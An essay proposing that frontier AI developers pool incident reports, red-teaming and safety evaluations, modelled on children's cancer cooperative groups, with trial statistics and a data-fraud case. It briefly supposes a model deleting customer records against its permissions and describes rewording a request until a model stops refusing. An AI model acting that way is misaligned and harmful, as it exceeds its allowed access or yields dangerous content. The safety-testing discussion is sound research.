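# Cooperative networks for pooled safety testing of frontier AI, on the model of childhood cancer research

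## What is a cooperative group, and what would one for AI safety do?

A cooperative group is a standing network of hospitals that enrols patients in shared studies. Every hospital in a study follows the same protocol, a written plan that sets which patients may enter, what treatment they get, what the doctors measure and how the statisticians analyse it. One office, the group's data centre, registers the cases, holds the records and does the statistics. American cancer specialists set up the first of these groups in the mid-1950s to test drugs against leukaemia, and doctors who treat children have come to rely on them far more than doctors who treat adults.

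Some researchers and company officials now want frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, to pool part of their safety work as well. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are rivals, and each knows far more about the failings of its own models than about anyone else's. A cooperative group for AI safety would be a standing arrangement for these companies to share reports of things going wrong, attack one another's models to find weaknesses, and run the same tests.

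### Too few patients in any one hospital

Childhood cancer is rare. BioMed Central's *Sharing data for the benefit of children with cancer* reports fewer than 16,000 new cases a year among American children and adolescents. Leukaemia, the most common kind, accounts for fewer than 4,000 of them, and some very rare kinds for fewer than 200. By comparison, more than 20,000 patients took part in the trials that led to the approval of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. If 16,000 cases were spread evenly over some 230 hospitals, each would get about 70 a year, perhaps 17 of them leukaemias. A doctor at one of those hospitals could need many years to compare two leukaemia treatments, and by then the available drugs would probably have changed. Gregory Reaman, who chaired the Children's Oncology Group, said in NCI Cancer Bulletin's *Building on 50 Years of Cooperative Research* (2008) that no single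 hospital or cancer programme had enough patients to support clinical research alone.

In the late 1940s, Sidney Farber used compounds that block folic acid to bring children with leukaemia into remission, meaning that the signs of the disease temporarily disappeared. *Progress in Childhood Cancer* (O'Leary, Krailo and colleagues, 2008), the Children's Oncology Group's own history, reports that half of the children who received such drugs between 1948 and 1952 died within eight months. By the mid-1950s, a second class of drugs had extended this to a year. Doctors now had several drugs that worked briefly, but no good way to find out which drug or combination worked best.

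Campaigners led by Mary Lasker persuaded Congress to give the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the US government's cancer research agency, $25 million for research on chemotherapy. The NCI used the money to form the Cancer Chemotherapy National Service Center, which supplied university scientists with drugs and services and sponsored programmes for institutions to work together. Under one of these programmes, eight doctors at hospitals and medical schools from New York to Los Angeles formed the Acute Leukemia Chemotherapy Cooperative Study Group A in 1955.

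Sources disagree about whether Group A was the first cooperative group. O'Leary and colleagues trace their own line back to the first one. An obituary of the NCI's Gordon Zubrod at the Cancer History Project identifies the first as Acute Leukemia Group B, which grew out of a trial of the drug methotrexate at the NCI and a hospital in Buffalo. The two groups started at nearly the same time, and the order matters little.

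In its first trial, between 1955 and 1956, Group A compared 6-mercaptopurine alone with 6-mercaptopurine plus a second drug, azaserine. It enrolled 168 children who had received no earlier treatment, and later removed 30 of them because their disease had progressed and they needed corticosteroids. Adding azaserine made no statistical difference to the number of remissions or to how long complete remissions lasted. The journal *Blood* published the results in 1960. The network was only about a year old when it organized the trial, and none of its members could have run the comparison as quickly alone. The negative result spared later patients a drug that did not help.

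### Growth and merger

By 1959 the group had 12 institutions. Its first progress report covered 542 patients on five combination protocols and mentioned another 326 whom the group considered ineligible, more than a third of the total and a sign of how untidy early pooling was. By 1964 the members had placed 1,485 newly diagnosed children on a series of protocols. By 1967 the group had its first constitution and a shorter name, the Children's Cancer Study Group. In 1968, when it had 25 member institutions, a new chair, Denman Hammond, set up an operations centre with data and statistics departments, and the group formed standing committees for each disease and each medical discipline. The group had started with eight doctors and a question about two drugs, and it took more than a decade to become the fully developed institution that outsiders now admire.

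Three other groups joined the field by different routes:

- The National Wilms' Tumor Study Group grew out of a single trial. The Children's Cancer Study Group had tested one course of the drug actinomycin D against repeated courses in 113 children with a kidney cancer, Wilms' tumour. Of those on repeated courses 86 per cent stayed in complete remission, against 48 per cent of the others. Planning for a dedicated group began in 1968.
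- The Intergroup Rhabdomyosarcoma Study Group, for a cancer of the soft tissues, started from a task force that members of three existing groups formed in 1970 at the suggestion of an NCI official. It opened its first protocol in 1972.
- The Pediatric Oncology Group began as the children's section of a south-western network that dated from 1956, and separated from its parent in 1980.

Having many separate groups caused problems. In 1974, twenty years after the first groups began, Zubrod, who had done more than anyone at the NCI to build the system, complained about this to one of the institute's advisory committees. He was speaking of all cancer groups, for adults as well as children. He thought it was fine to have several sources of ideas, but he found overlapping work, no standard protocols for identical diseases, no uniform definitions or ways of reporting data, and too little exchange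 of information.

The four paediatric groups opened merger talks in late 1998 and became the Children's Oncology Group in 2000. Vita Land, executive officer of the Pediatric Oncology Group, called the merger "partly the price of our success" in an interview for Oncology News International's *Four Pediatric Cancer Groups to Merge by 2000*. Doctors were by then curing 70 to 75 per cent of children with acute lymphocytic leukaemia and 90 per cent of those with Wilms' tumour. With cure rates that high, a trial needs very large numbers of patients to show that a new treatment is better.

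The arithmetic behind her remark is worth seeing once. Under the usual conventions (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), the number of patients a trial needs on each treatment is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the cure rates of the old and the new treatment. Suppose the new treatment halves the number of children whom the old one fails. If the old one cures 50 per cent, the rate rises to 75 per cent and the trial needs about 55 children on each side. If the old one cures 90 per cent, the same halving moves the rate only to 95 per cent, and the trial needs about 430 on each side. The gap between the rates has shrunk from 25 points to 5, and the formula squares it. The paediatric groups had already been running joint studies to reach such numbers, but each joint study meant two operations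 offices, double monitoring of patient registration and several rounds of ethical approval.

Land also spoke of outside pressure. Congress and various oversight bodies wanted clinical trials to run more efficiently, and one major recommendation was that cooperative groups combine their administrations. The Children's Oncology Group's *Our History* describes the merger as voluntary, which is fair enough, though the groups expected to be pushed to merge and preferred to act first. The NCI helped by adjusting grant deadlines and adding money.

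Anyone who wants to copy the plan needs to consider its membership requirements and how its grant proposals would be reviewed. Land expected the new group to require each research team to see at least 12 new cases a year and to register at least half of its eligible patients on approved trials, or 35 patients, whichever was less. Since the group would contain most of the field's researchers, it was unclear who would be left to review its grant proposals. Land answered that the groups already reviewed proposals thoroughly among themselves, but this does not fully address the lack of outside reviewers.

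In 2008 O'Leary and colleagues counted more than 5,000 specialists in the group, at about 230 centres in the United States, Canada, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Australia and New Zealand. Those centres saw 90 to 95 per cent of all American children under 15 with newly diagnosed cancer. Where a trial was open, 50 to 60 per cent of eligible children enrolled. Enrolment fell sharply with age. The NCI Cancer Bulletin reported rates above 90 per cent for children of five and younger, 50 per cent between 10 and 15, and 15 to 25 per cent for adolescents of 15 to 19. Even the adolescent rate was higher than in adult cancer medicine, where a few per cent of eligible patients took part in research. Over the group's first half-century, long-term survival rose from under 10 per cent to almost 80 per cent, which the group credits mainly to its trials.

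### Three things AI developers could pool

The AI proposal uses a few more terms. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted in a way that could have caused it. If a model with access to a company's computers deletes the customer records, that is an incident. If it tries to but a permission setting stops it, that is also an incident, of the kind safety engineers call a near miss. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer might spend a week rewording a request for a dangerous recipe until the model stops refusing. A safety evaluation is a repeatable test that scores a model for dangerous capabilities or harmful behaviour. It has to stay the same from one model to the next so that the scores can be compared, whereas red-teamers improvise to find weaknesses nobody had thought of.

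A cooperative group for AI safety could have three functions:

- Sharing incidents would pool cases, so that a failure too rare for one company to recognise as a pattern might show up across several.
- Joint red-teaming would pool the skill and the habits of mind of different testers, each of whom is likely to try attacks that the model's own makers overlooked.
- Common evaluations would pool the measuring instrument, so that a score from one company could stand next to a score from another.

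Nicholas Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a paper on US competition law, comes closest to setting these out together. It lists the ways developers could work together directly, including sharing incidents and near misses, and joint testing, in which he combines red-teaming of one another's models with standardised evaluations. He also lists several more ambitious forms, including shared computing power for safety work, jointly built models for testing, and agreements to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold.

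Red-teaming and evaluations are worth treating separately because they require different commitments from a company. To let a rival attack its model, a developer must grant access, perhaps with some safeguards switched off. To run a common evaluation, it need only agree on a method and publish the score. Sharing incidents requires none of this, but the developer must tell competitors about its own embarrassing failures. A developer could reasonably agree to one of these and refuse the others.

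The three also differ in how closely they resemble the hospitals' work. Registering incidents is much like registering patients, and a common evaluation is much like a common protocol. Cross-testing, in which one developer runs its own tests on another developer's model, has no real counterpart, since hospitals in a cooperative group do not try to make each other's treatments fail. The nearest equivalent is central review, in which one panel re-examines every hospital's cases to apply the same standard to all of them.

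The individual parts of this package were proposed before the package itself. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers share incidents through collaborative channels routinely instead of case by case. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues for a dedicated organisation to handle AI security incidents and near misses, modelled on the centres through which firms in other industries warn one another of cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) adds joint evaluations and suggests that participants start by exchanging methods and only gradually come to accept each other's results. The companies also have their own plans, including a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

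Comparing AI developers with the childhood cancer groups is a proposal that nobody appears to have made in print. Other comparisons are common. The closest one from biomedicine is in Lilian Coral's *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, which holds up the Human Genome Project as the example to follow and rejects nuclear weapons as a counterproductive one. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024) proposes shared testing laboratories, but for the AI tools that hospitals use, not for frontier models. Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, prefers the comparison with aviation, where companies have long helped one another improve safety; 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026) summarizes his remarks to Bloomberg in Chinese.

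Hospitals in a cooperative group share an office, a set of protocols and a store of records and tissue samples, while each keeps its own patients, doctors and budget. A member gives up the freedom to treat study patients by its own plan and to keep the results to itself. Writers who want governments or companies to develop AI jointly tend to cite larger projects as models. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* mentions CERN (the European particle physics laboratory), the Manhattan Project, the International Space Station, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the fusion reactor ITER. Most of these were projects to build one very large thing.

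## What can pooled cases show that one institution cannot see?

Before a trial opens, doctors choose the smallest improvement worth finding, then use the sample-size formula to calculate how many patients they need in each treatment group, or "arm", to distinguish that improvement from chance.

The formula's constant, 7.85, is (1.960 + 0.842)². The first value corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the second to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call the trial's power. Both are standard values from the bell curve, and *Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, lists them in a table. The bracket, p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), measures how much outcomes vary by chance and is largest when survival is 50 per cent.

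If 40 per cent of patients survive on the old treatment and 60 per cent on the new one, the bracket is 0.48 and the squared gap is 0.04, so each arm needs about 95 patients. If the rates are 90 and 93 per cent, the bracket shrinks to 0.155, but the squared gap shrinks much more, to 0.0009, so each arm needs about 1,350. *Statistical primer* uses a slightly different version of the formula, which gives 97 and 1,356.

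The table converts these numbers into years for a hospital with 20 eligible patients a year and a group with 200. Both intakes are illustrative, but the second is realistic, since O'Leary and colleagues report that Group A was enrolling 200 to 250 patients a year by 1964.

| Survival, old and new treatment | Patients in both arms | One hospital, 20 a year | Group, 200 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 190 | 9.5 years | 1 year |
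| 90% and 93% | about 2,700 | 135 years | 13.5 years |

These times are optimistic because they assume every eligible family agrees to take part, and they leave out the years of follow-up after the last child enrols. If only half the families agree, each of the four times doubles.

### The Wilms' tumour trial of 1968

Large effects can be detected with far fewer patients. In the trial that gave rise to the National Wilms' Tumor Study Group, repeated courses of actinomycin D over 15 months kept 86 per cent of children in remission, against 48 per cent for a single course. For those two rates, the formula gives a requirement of 21 children in each arm, and the trial had 113 in all.

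If the 113 children were split about evenly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 38-point difference runs from roughly 22 to 54 points. So the trial showed beyond reasonable doubt that the treatment helped, but not precisely how much. The doctors could not have counted on such a clear result, because a trial of that size had less than an 80 per cent chance of detecting any improvement smaller than about 25 points. With 86 per cent now in remission, it would take about 300 children in each arm to detect a treatment that halved the remaining failures, a problem the later Wilms' tumour studies also faced.

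The same arithmetic applies to comparing AI models, and *evalci* (2026) describes a software tool that does it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) found that testers need about 4,670 prompts (requests put to a model) for each model to tell one that responds harmfully to 1 per cent of prompts from one that responds harmfully to 0.5 per cent. The hospital formula gives the same number. The largest of the eight published test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

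### When nothing goes wrong

Safety testers often have a different problem. They have run a model many times without a failure and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. If a model fails with probability p on each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs would be less than 5 per cent. Drug researchers apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

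If five developers have each completed 6,000 clean runs, each alone can put the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000. Pooling their 30,000 runs lowers the bound to 1 in 10,000.

Even the pooled figure is weak given how heavily people use these models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 250,000 failures a day if ordinary messages were as likely to cause failures as the test prompts. Testers usually pick prompts that are more likely to cause failures, so the true number would probably be lower, but nobody can calculate it from the test.

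The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial monitored side effects before they accept a count of zero. In AI testing, the grader is often another AI model, which also makes mistakes. If it misses half of all failures, the bound doubles, and 6,000 clean runs support a bound of only 1 in 1,000. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes that testers first measure how often the grader is right and wrong, then adjust the pass mark to allow for its errors.

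The risk that remains after a clean record can also depend on whether a model keeps its progress when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous four-step task in which a model has failed all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the 40 test runs cover up to 169 real-world attempts before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 per cent. If it keeps its progress, they cover only 10. Developers who pool clean records would therefore need to record how much progress a model loses when an attempt fails.

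### Thirty thousand runs worth five thousand

The figure of 1 in 10,000 depended on the word "independent". Real test runs come in families, because testers repeat the same task many times or write dozens of variations on one prompt. Survey statisticians met this problem long ago, when they interviewed several people in each household. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits their correction, the design effect, to Leslie Kish's work of 1965:

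design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs in each family, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs within a family. ρ is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every repeat of a task gives the same result. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the 30,000 pooled runs consist of 300 tasks, each repeated 100 times, with a ρ of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the runs are about as informative as 5,000 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,700. Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough guide for rare failures, but clustering always makes a clean record weaker evidence.

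A ρ of 0.05 may be too low. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues repeatedly asked AI agents (models that use tools and work through several steps) the same questions, in most cases 64 times each. On one set of questions, the correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. At 0.30, a hundred repeats of a task are equivalent to about three independent runs, and the 30,000 are equivalent to fewer than 1,000. But they measured whether agents answered ordinary questions correctly, and rare dangerous behaviour could cluster more or less than correct answers do.

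Adding new tasks helps much more than repeating the same ones. However often testers repeat one task, the repeats give no more information than 1/ρ independent runs, which is 20 when ρ is 0.05. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues with 400 runs in total, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68 per cent lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's score on one fixed set of questions from its likely score on all similar questions. The second is always less certain, because the testers might have picked other questions.

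Graders cause the same problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven AI models judged each of 250 answers ten times under each of three sets of instructions. On the more balanced part of the data, ten judgments by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that analysts who ignore the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions report standard errors 53 to 70 per cent too small, and that the problem gets worse as they collect more data. If five developers all used the same grader and it had a weakness, pooling would give them more results with the same error.

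### One bad model among five

Pooling can also mislead even when every run is independent. Suppose one of the five developers has a model that fails once in 2,000 runs, while the other four models never fail. If each developer contributes the same number of runs, the pooled rate is 1 in 10,000. Anyone who sees only that average will underestimate the first model's failure rate by a factor of five.

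A pool of five models can show no failures even if one of them fails, on average, once in 2,000 runs. That model has a 5 per cent chance of getting through its own 6,000 runs without a failure, and the clean runs of the other four do not affect that chance. The 95 per cent bound for the worst of the five models is therefore still 1 in 2,000, the same as before pooling. The developers have learned more about the average of their models, but people use individual models. Pooling is more useful to hospitals, because those in a shared study give the same drugs by the same protocol and want to know the average effect of those drugs.

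The obvious fix is to publish results separately for each model. In the illustration, the bad model would fail three times on average in its 6,000 runs, and the others would not fail at all. Three failures on one model are some evidence that it is worse, but if all five models were equally prone to fail, all three failures would still occur in the same model one time in 25. The developers would then want more runs of that model, which are easy to get.

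Five models are also too few to support claims about frontier models in general. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models for cultural values, warns that even with 11 to 20 models, significance tests designed to give false positives 5 per cent of the time give them 8 to 12 per cent of the time.

### What is cheap and what is scarce

Unlike a hospital, which cannot make more patients, a developer can go from 6,000 runs to 30,000 by paying for more computing time, without the help of four rivals. Researchers are also finding ways to learn about rare failures from fewer runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a model is to answer each test prompt harmfully, even if it has not yet done so. The highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, so the trend can be extended to much larger numbers.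 When 900 prompts were used to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts for misuse were correct to within a factor of ten. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and an inventive attacker would break that assumption.

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 by plain repetition can take about a million runs. Liu and colleagues instead pause the model partway through its answers, copy those that seem to be heading towards a failure, and drop some of the rest. They then weight the results to keep the estimate unbiased. They choose which answers to copy by looking at the model's internal activity, which a developer can see in its own model but normally not in a rival's.

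A pool could therefore supply scarce things such as access to rivals' models and a variety of testers. Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred attacks by one expert as a single trial if each attack is shaped by the reply to the last. But one good trial can provide strong evidence. In Kaur's illustrative figures, a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, so if it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If an unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000, testers using a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much. To find out whether a campaign is that effective, testers have to try it on a model they know to be dangerous. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

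Real cases are even scarcer. Kaur knows of no large public collection of genuine attacks on AI models, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing tests. A single case can also be stronger evidence than a long clean record, but only when failures are rare. Kaur compared the two for a 520-prompt test of whether a model fails once in 10,000 prompts or half as often. One observed failure provided about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result, meaning no failures in all 520 prompts. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the clean result was the stronger evidence.

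AI developers are closest to the hospitals' position when they study incidents. Suppose a certain kind of failure occurs at each of five companies once every two years on average, independently of the others. In any one year, a given company has about a 9 per cent chance of seeing it at least twice, the minimum that would suggest a pattern. Across all five companies, the chance of at least two cases is about 71 per cent. To turn those cases into a rate, the companies would also need to know the number of uses from which they arose.

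## How does a cooperative group run one study across many hospitals?

To work out how often a treatment fails, doctors have to count everyone who received it, including patients who did well and never came back. Cooperative groups get this count by registering every child before treatment starts. Most of their other rules exist so that doctors with different employers and habits do the same things and record them in the same way.

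In 1969, for example, three cooperative groups set up the National Wilms' Tumor Study Group to study this kidney cancer together. *Management of Wilms' tumor* (Bhatnagar, 2009) reports that more than 250 centres joined and enrolled 70 to 80 per cent of Wilms' patients in participating countries. The group ran five studies, the last of which ended in 2003.

### Choosing a question and writing the protocol

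A study begins in a committee of doctors and scientists who specialise in one disease. They have to agree on which question to ask, because if 250 hospitals each pursued their own idea, they would soon run out of patients. The British children's cancer group gives every hospital a say, as Ablett and Pinkerton (2003) describe in *Recruiting children into cancer trials*. A working group presents its idea at one of two national meetings a year. If the members approve, the working group writes the full protocol and brings it back six months later. That was too slow for some trials run with drug companies, so the British group let the earliest tests of new drugs go ahead after a single national discussion.

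The committee also needs a standard treatment to compare with the new one. In the Wilms' studies, each result helped set the standard for the next study. Doctors treated children according to the stage of the tumour. A stage I tumour is confined to the kidney and a stage II tumour extends beyond it, but surgeons can remove both completely. At stage III some tumour remains in the abdomen, and at stage IV it has spread to distant organs such as the lungs. The table gives the main results reported by O'Leary and colleagues.

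| Study | What doctors could leave out | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abdominal radiation for children under 2 with stage I tumours | Two drugs together, vincristine and actinomycin D, at stages II and III |
| 2 | Chemotherapy beyond six months at stage I | A third drug, doxorubicin, for irradiated children at stages II to IV |
| 3 | Half the radiation dose at stage III; a fourth drug, cyclophosphamide, at stage IV | Doxorubicin at stage III |
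| 4 | Nine of 15 months of chemotherapy at stages III and IV, for tumours of the favourable type | A simpler schedule for actinomycin D, as effective as the old one |
| 5 | No random comparison | Two genetic changes that marked out children at higher risk |

The middle column matters as much as the last one because these children had decades ahead of them. The group later studied how radiation, chemotherapy and the loss of a kidney had affected the survivors.

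Showing that a treatment is unnecessary takes many patients, since a small trial can easily miss a real loss. Suppose 90 per cent of children survive on the full treatment, and doctors want to be confident that a shorter course lowers survival by no more than five points. If the two courses are equally good, the usual sample-size formula, with five points as the largest acceptable loss, gives about 565 children in each arm. The Wilms' studies divided their patients by stage, so each comparison included only some of them.

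A shared protocol makes results comparable only among the hospitals that follow it. European doctors began their own studies of Wilms' tumour in 1971 and came to give chemotherapy before surgery, to shrink the tumour and make it less likely to burst during the operation. The Americans operated first. Because the drugs change the tumour before a pathologist sees it, a European stage II is not the same as an American one. Bhatnagar found that the two approaches had almost equal outcomes and that doctors were still arguing about them nearly four decades later. The British group assigned some of its own patients to each approach. Giving chemotherapy first led to lower stages, fewer surgical complications and less treatment overall, so the group joined the European study.

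Before any hospital can enrol a child, an ethics committee has to approve the protocol. In Britain the lead investigator, usually a busy clinician, used to apply to the nearest committee authorised to review trials at several hospitals. The group opened only six to eight protocols a year, but the applications could go to almost any such committee in the country. The group later arranged for one committee to review them all, and the head of its data centre prepared the paperwork. Ablett and Pinkerton report much shorter start-up times after this change, although each hospital still needed local approval.

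American hospitals can now rely on one central ethics board, according to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Guidelines for Auditing Clinical Trials* (2025). Each local investigator sends the board a yearly worksheet on conditions at the hospital. When a group amends a protocol, the responsible board generally has 90 days to approve or reject the change, or 120 days outside the United States. Without a deadline, some hospitals could keep using the old version long after the others had switched.

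### Registration and random assignment

Once the family has consented, the hospital registers the child with the group and the child receives a study number. Registration happens before anyone knows how the patient will do, because otherwise some hospitals would leave out their failures. The British group also keeps screening logs in its earliest-phase drug trials, listing the patients who did not enter and the reasons, such as a missing ethics approval, a failure to meet the entry criteria or a family's refusal.

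A random procedure then assigns the child's treatment. If doctors chose, they might give the new drug to their sickest patients, or to their strongest, and nobody could tell how much of the difference in results came from the drug. Families can find random assignment hard to accept. Ablett and Pinkerton describe trials that assign treatment on the first day, when a doctor who has just met the parents must tell them that their child has cancer, invite them into a study and explain that the treatment will be chosen at random.

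### Central review of pathology

A protocol that treats two types of tumour differently depends on every hospital telling them apart. In the Wilms' studies, a central panel re-examined tumour samples from all the hospitals. Beckwith and Palmer published the early results in 1978. They separated tumours with a favourable appearance under the microscope from those with an unfavourable one, which mostly meant anaplasia (cells with very large, abnormal nuclei). The review also identified two rare kidney cancers, clear cell sarcoma and rhabdoid tumour.

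Few hospitals could have seen the pattern by themselves. If a hospital treats two Wilms' tumours a year and one in ten is unfavourable, its pathologist will see an unfavourable one about once every five years.

The label greatly changes a child's treatment. Under the American protocol that Bhatnagar describes, a child with a favourable stage II tumour receives two drugs for 18 weeks. A child with an unfavourable tumour at the same stage receives five drugs for 24 weeks, as well as radiation.

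Wrong labels also weaken a trial. Suppose a new drug raises survival from 50 to 70 per cent in children with unfavourable tumours. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 90 of these children in each arm to detect the difference. Now suppose hospitals mislabelled a quarter of the children in the trial, who really have favourable tumours and a 90 per cent chance of survival on either treatment. Survival in the two arms becomes 60 and 75 per cent, and the trial needs about 150 children in each.

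The fifth Wilms' study gave all children at the same stage the same treatment, so that differences in outcome would reflect differences between the tumours. Children with favourable tumours did worse if the tumour had lost genetic material from particular parts of chromosomes 1 and 16. Later studies classified each tumour by its stage and biology before setting the type and length of treatment.

Besides pathology, the National Cancer Institute lists radiotherapy, surgery, imaging and the use of experimental drugs among the areas that the groups' central panels review.

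### Watching for harm

While a trial runs, hospitals send forms to the data centre on treatment, side effects and outcomes. In the British group, a coordinator and a statistician assigned to each trial check the quality of the data and chase missing forms. The doctor in charge of the study visits regularly to see whether hospitals are following the protocol. If a scan or a tissue sample is hard to interpret, they ask the lead radiologist or pathologist on the working group.

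Someone also has to look at the results before the trial is over, in case one treatment is harming patients or is already clearly better. The doctors running the study should not do this, because they may hope for a particular answer, and seeing the early figures might change how they treat or recruit patients. The NCI therefore requires each group to have a data and safety monitoring board that is independent of the study's leaders and free of conflicts of interest. The board reviews the interim results and considers whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

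The board must also avoid overreacting to interim results. If statisticians test the accumulating results five times at equal intervals, accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. Boards therefore usually demand much stronger evidence at an early look than at the end.

The leukaemia trial CCG-1952, which the Children's Cancer Group opened in 1996, shows how safety monitoring works across many hospitals. *Oral 6-mercaptopurine versus oral 6-thioguanine and veno-occlusive disease in children* (2010) reports that 2,027 children in remission took part. Half continued with mercaptopurine, one of the drugs from the group's first trial, and half switched to thioguanine, a closely related drug. A second random assignment determined whether each child received one drug or three by injection into the spinal fluid, so the same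 children could help answer two questions.

Doctors then recognised that thioguanine could cause veno-occlusive disease, a blockage of the small veins in the liver. The investigators first cut the starting dose from 60 to 50 milligrams a day per square metre of body surface. Of the 1,017 children assigned to thioguanine, 257 switched to mercaptopurine after developing the liver disease or an unexpectedly low count of platelets, which help blood to clot.

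A slower complication appeared later. *Portal hypertension develops in a subset of children*, by Broxson, Dole and colleagues, described twelve children with enlarged spleens and high pressure in the vein that carries blood to the liver. In some of them, the complication developed only after treatment had ended. Once it emerged, the investigators switched every child still on thioguanine to mercaptopurine.

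If those twelve were all the cases among the 1,017 children, a hospital with ten children on thioguanine had about a one in nine chance of seeing at least one case, and less than a one in 100 chance of seeing two. A single case could easily look like bad luck, but pooling the hospitals' data brought twelve cases together.

Pooling also let researchers weigh the harm against the benefit. After seven years, event-free survival, the share of patients alive without a relapse or another defined bad event, was 84.1 per cent with thioguanine and 79.0 per cent with mercaptopurine. But overall survival was almost the same, at 91.9 and 91.2 per cent. Detecting a gap the size of the one in event-free survival takes about 900 children in each arm, so the trial was only just large enough.

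Two other trials had also compared the drugs. *Maintenance therapy for acute lymphoblastic leukemia* describes a combined analysis of about 4,000 children from all three trials. It found a significant gain in event-free survival only for boys under ten, and no gain in overall survival. A doctor who looked only at relapses in the first trial might have preferred thioguanine, but the case for long-term use was weak given its effect on the liver.

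### False data from Montreal

All these checks assume that hospitals report what happened. The National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), a cooperative group for adult cancers, discovered in 1990 that one of its hospitals had not done so. Bernard Fisher ran the group from Pittsburgh. Its best-known trial had compared removing the whole breast with lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and a little surrounding tissue. The results helped persuade surgeons that many women could keep their breast.

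In June 1990 the Pittsburgh staff noticed that one number on a form from St. Luc Hospital in Montreal did not match their records. According to The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer research, they were puzzled but not alarmed. Roger Poisson, the surgeon at St. Luc, recruited many patients, and Fisher had often praised him for it. An auditor visited in September and found more discrepancies and irregularities in the women's consent forms.

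The Roanoke Times reported that the falsifications ranged from moving the date of an operation by a few weeks to supplying follow-up data for two years after a patient had died. Changing a date can make an ineligible patient look eligible. The US government's Office of Research Integrity documented 115 instances of fraud, according to Time's *Breast Cancer*, while the historian Lerner puts the number of falsified cases at 99 in *Bernard Fisher's Battle Against the Radical Mastectomy*. The false data reached 14 studies, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Proposes Stricter Rules For Grantee Fraud Reporting* (1994).

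Most people first heard of the case in March 1994, when the *Chicago Tribune* reported it, almost four years after the first mismatched number was found. The Office of Research Integrity had found Poisson guilty of scientific misconduct in February 1993, and a short summary had appeared that June in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published two of the affected studies, said nobody had told him. Federal officials spent more than a year urging Fisher to publish a corrected analysis.

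Poisson was barred from US-funded research for eight years. Fisher resigned as head of the NSABP at the NCI's demand, although the Office of Research Integrity later made no finding of misconduct against him. He blamed the group's auditing delays on too little money and the extra work of a large prevention trial that had begun in 1992. The University Times, the University of Pittsburgh's newspaper, noted that falsified data from institutions other than the Montreal hospital later turned up in NSABP studies.

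The trial's medical conclusion held up. Auditors checked the records at St. Luc and other hospitals in the lumpectomy trial, and the NSABP published *Reanalysis and results after 12 years of follow up* in 1995. That paper and two other studies in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* supported the view that lumpectomy with radiation is as effective as removing the breast. The Los Angeles Times' *Lumpectomy Effectiveness Reaffirmed by 3 Studies* put the number of falsified cases in the lumpectomy trial at about half a dozen, too few to matter much in a large study. But women waited more than a year after the news broke for that reassurance, and the long silence probably damaged the group more than the false data damaged its results.

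### What auditors check now

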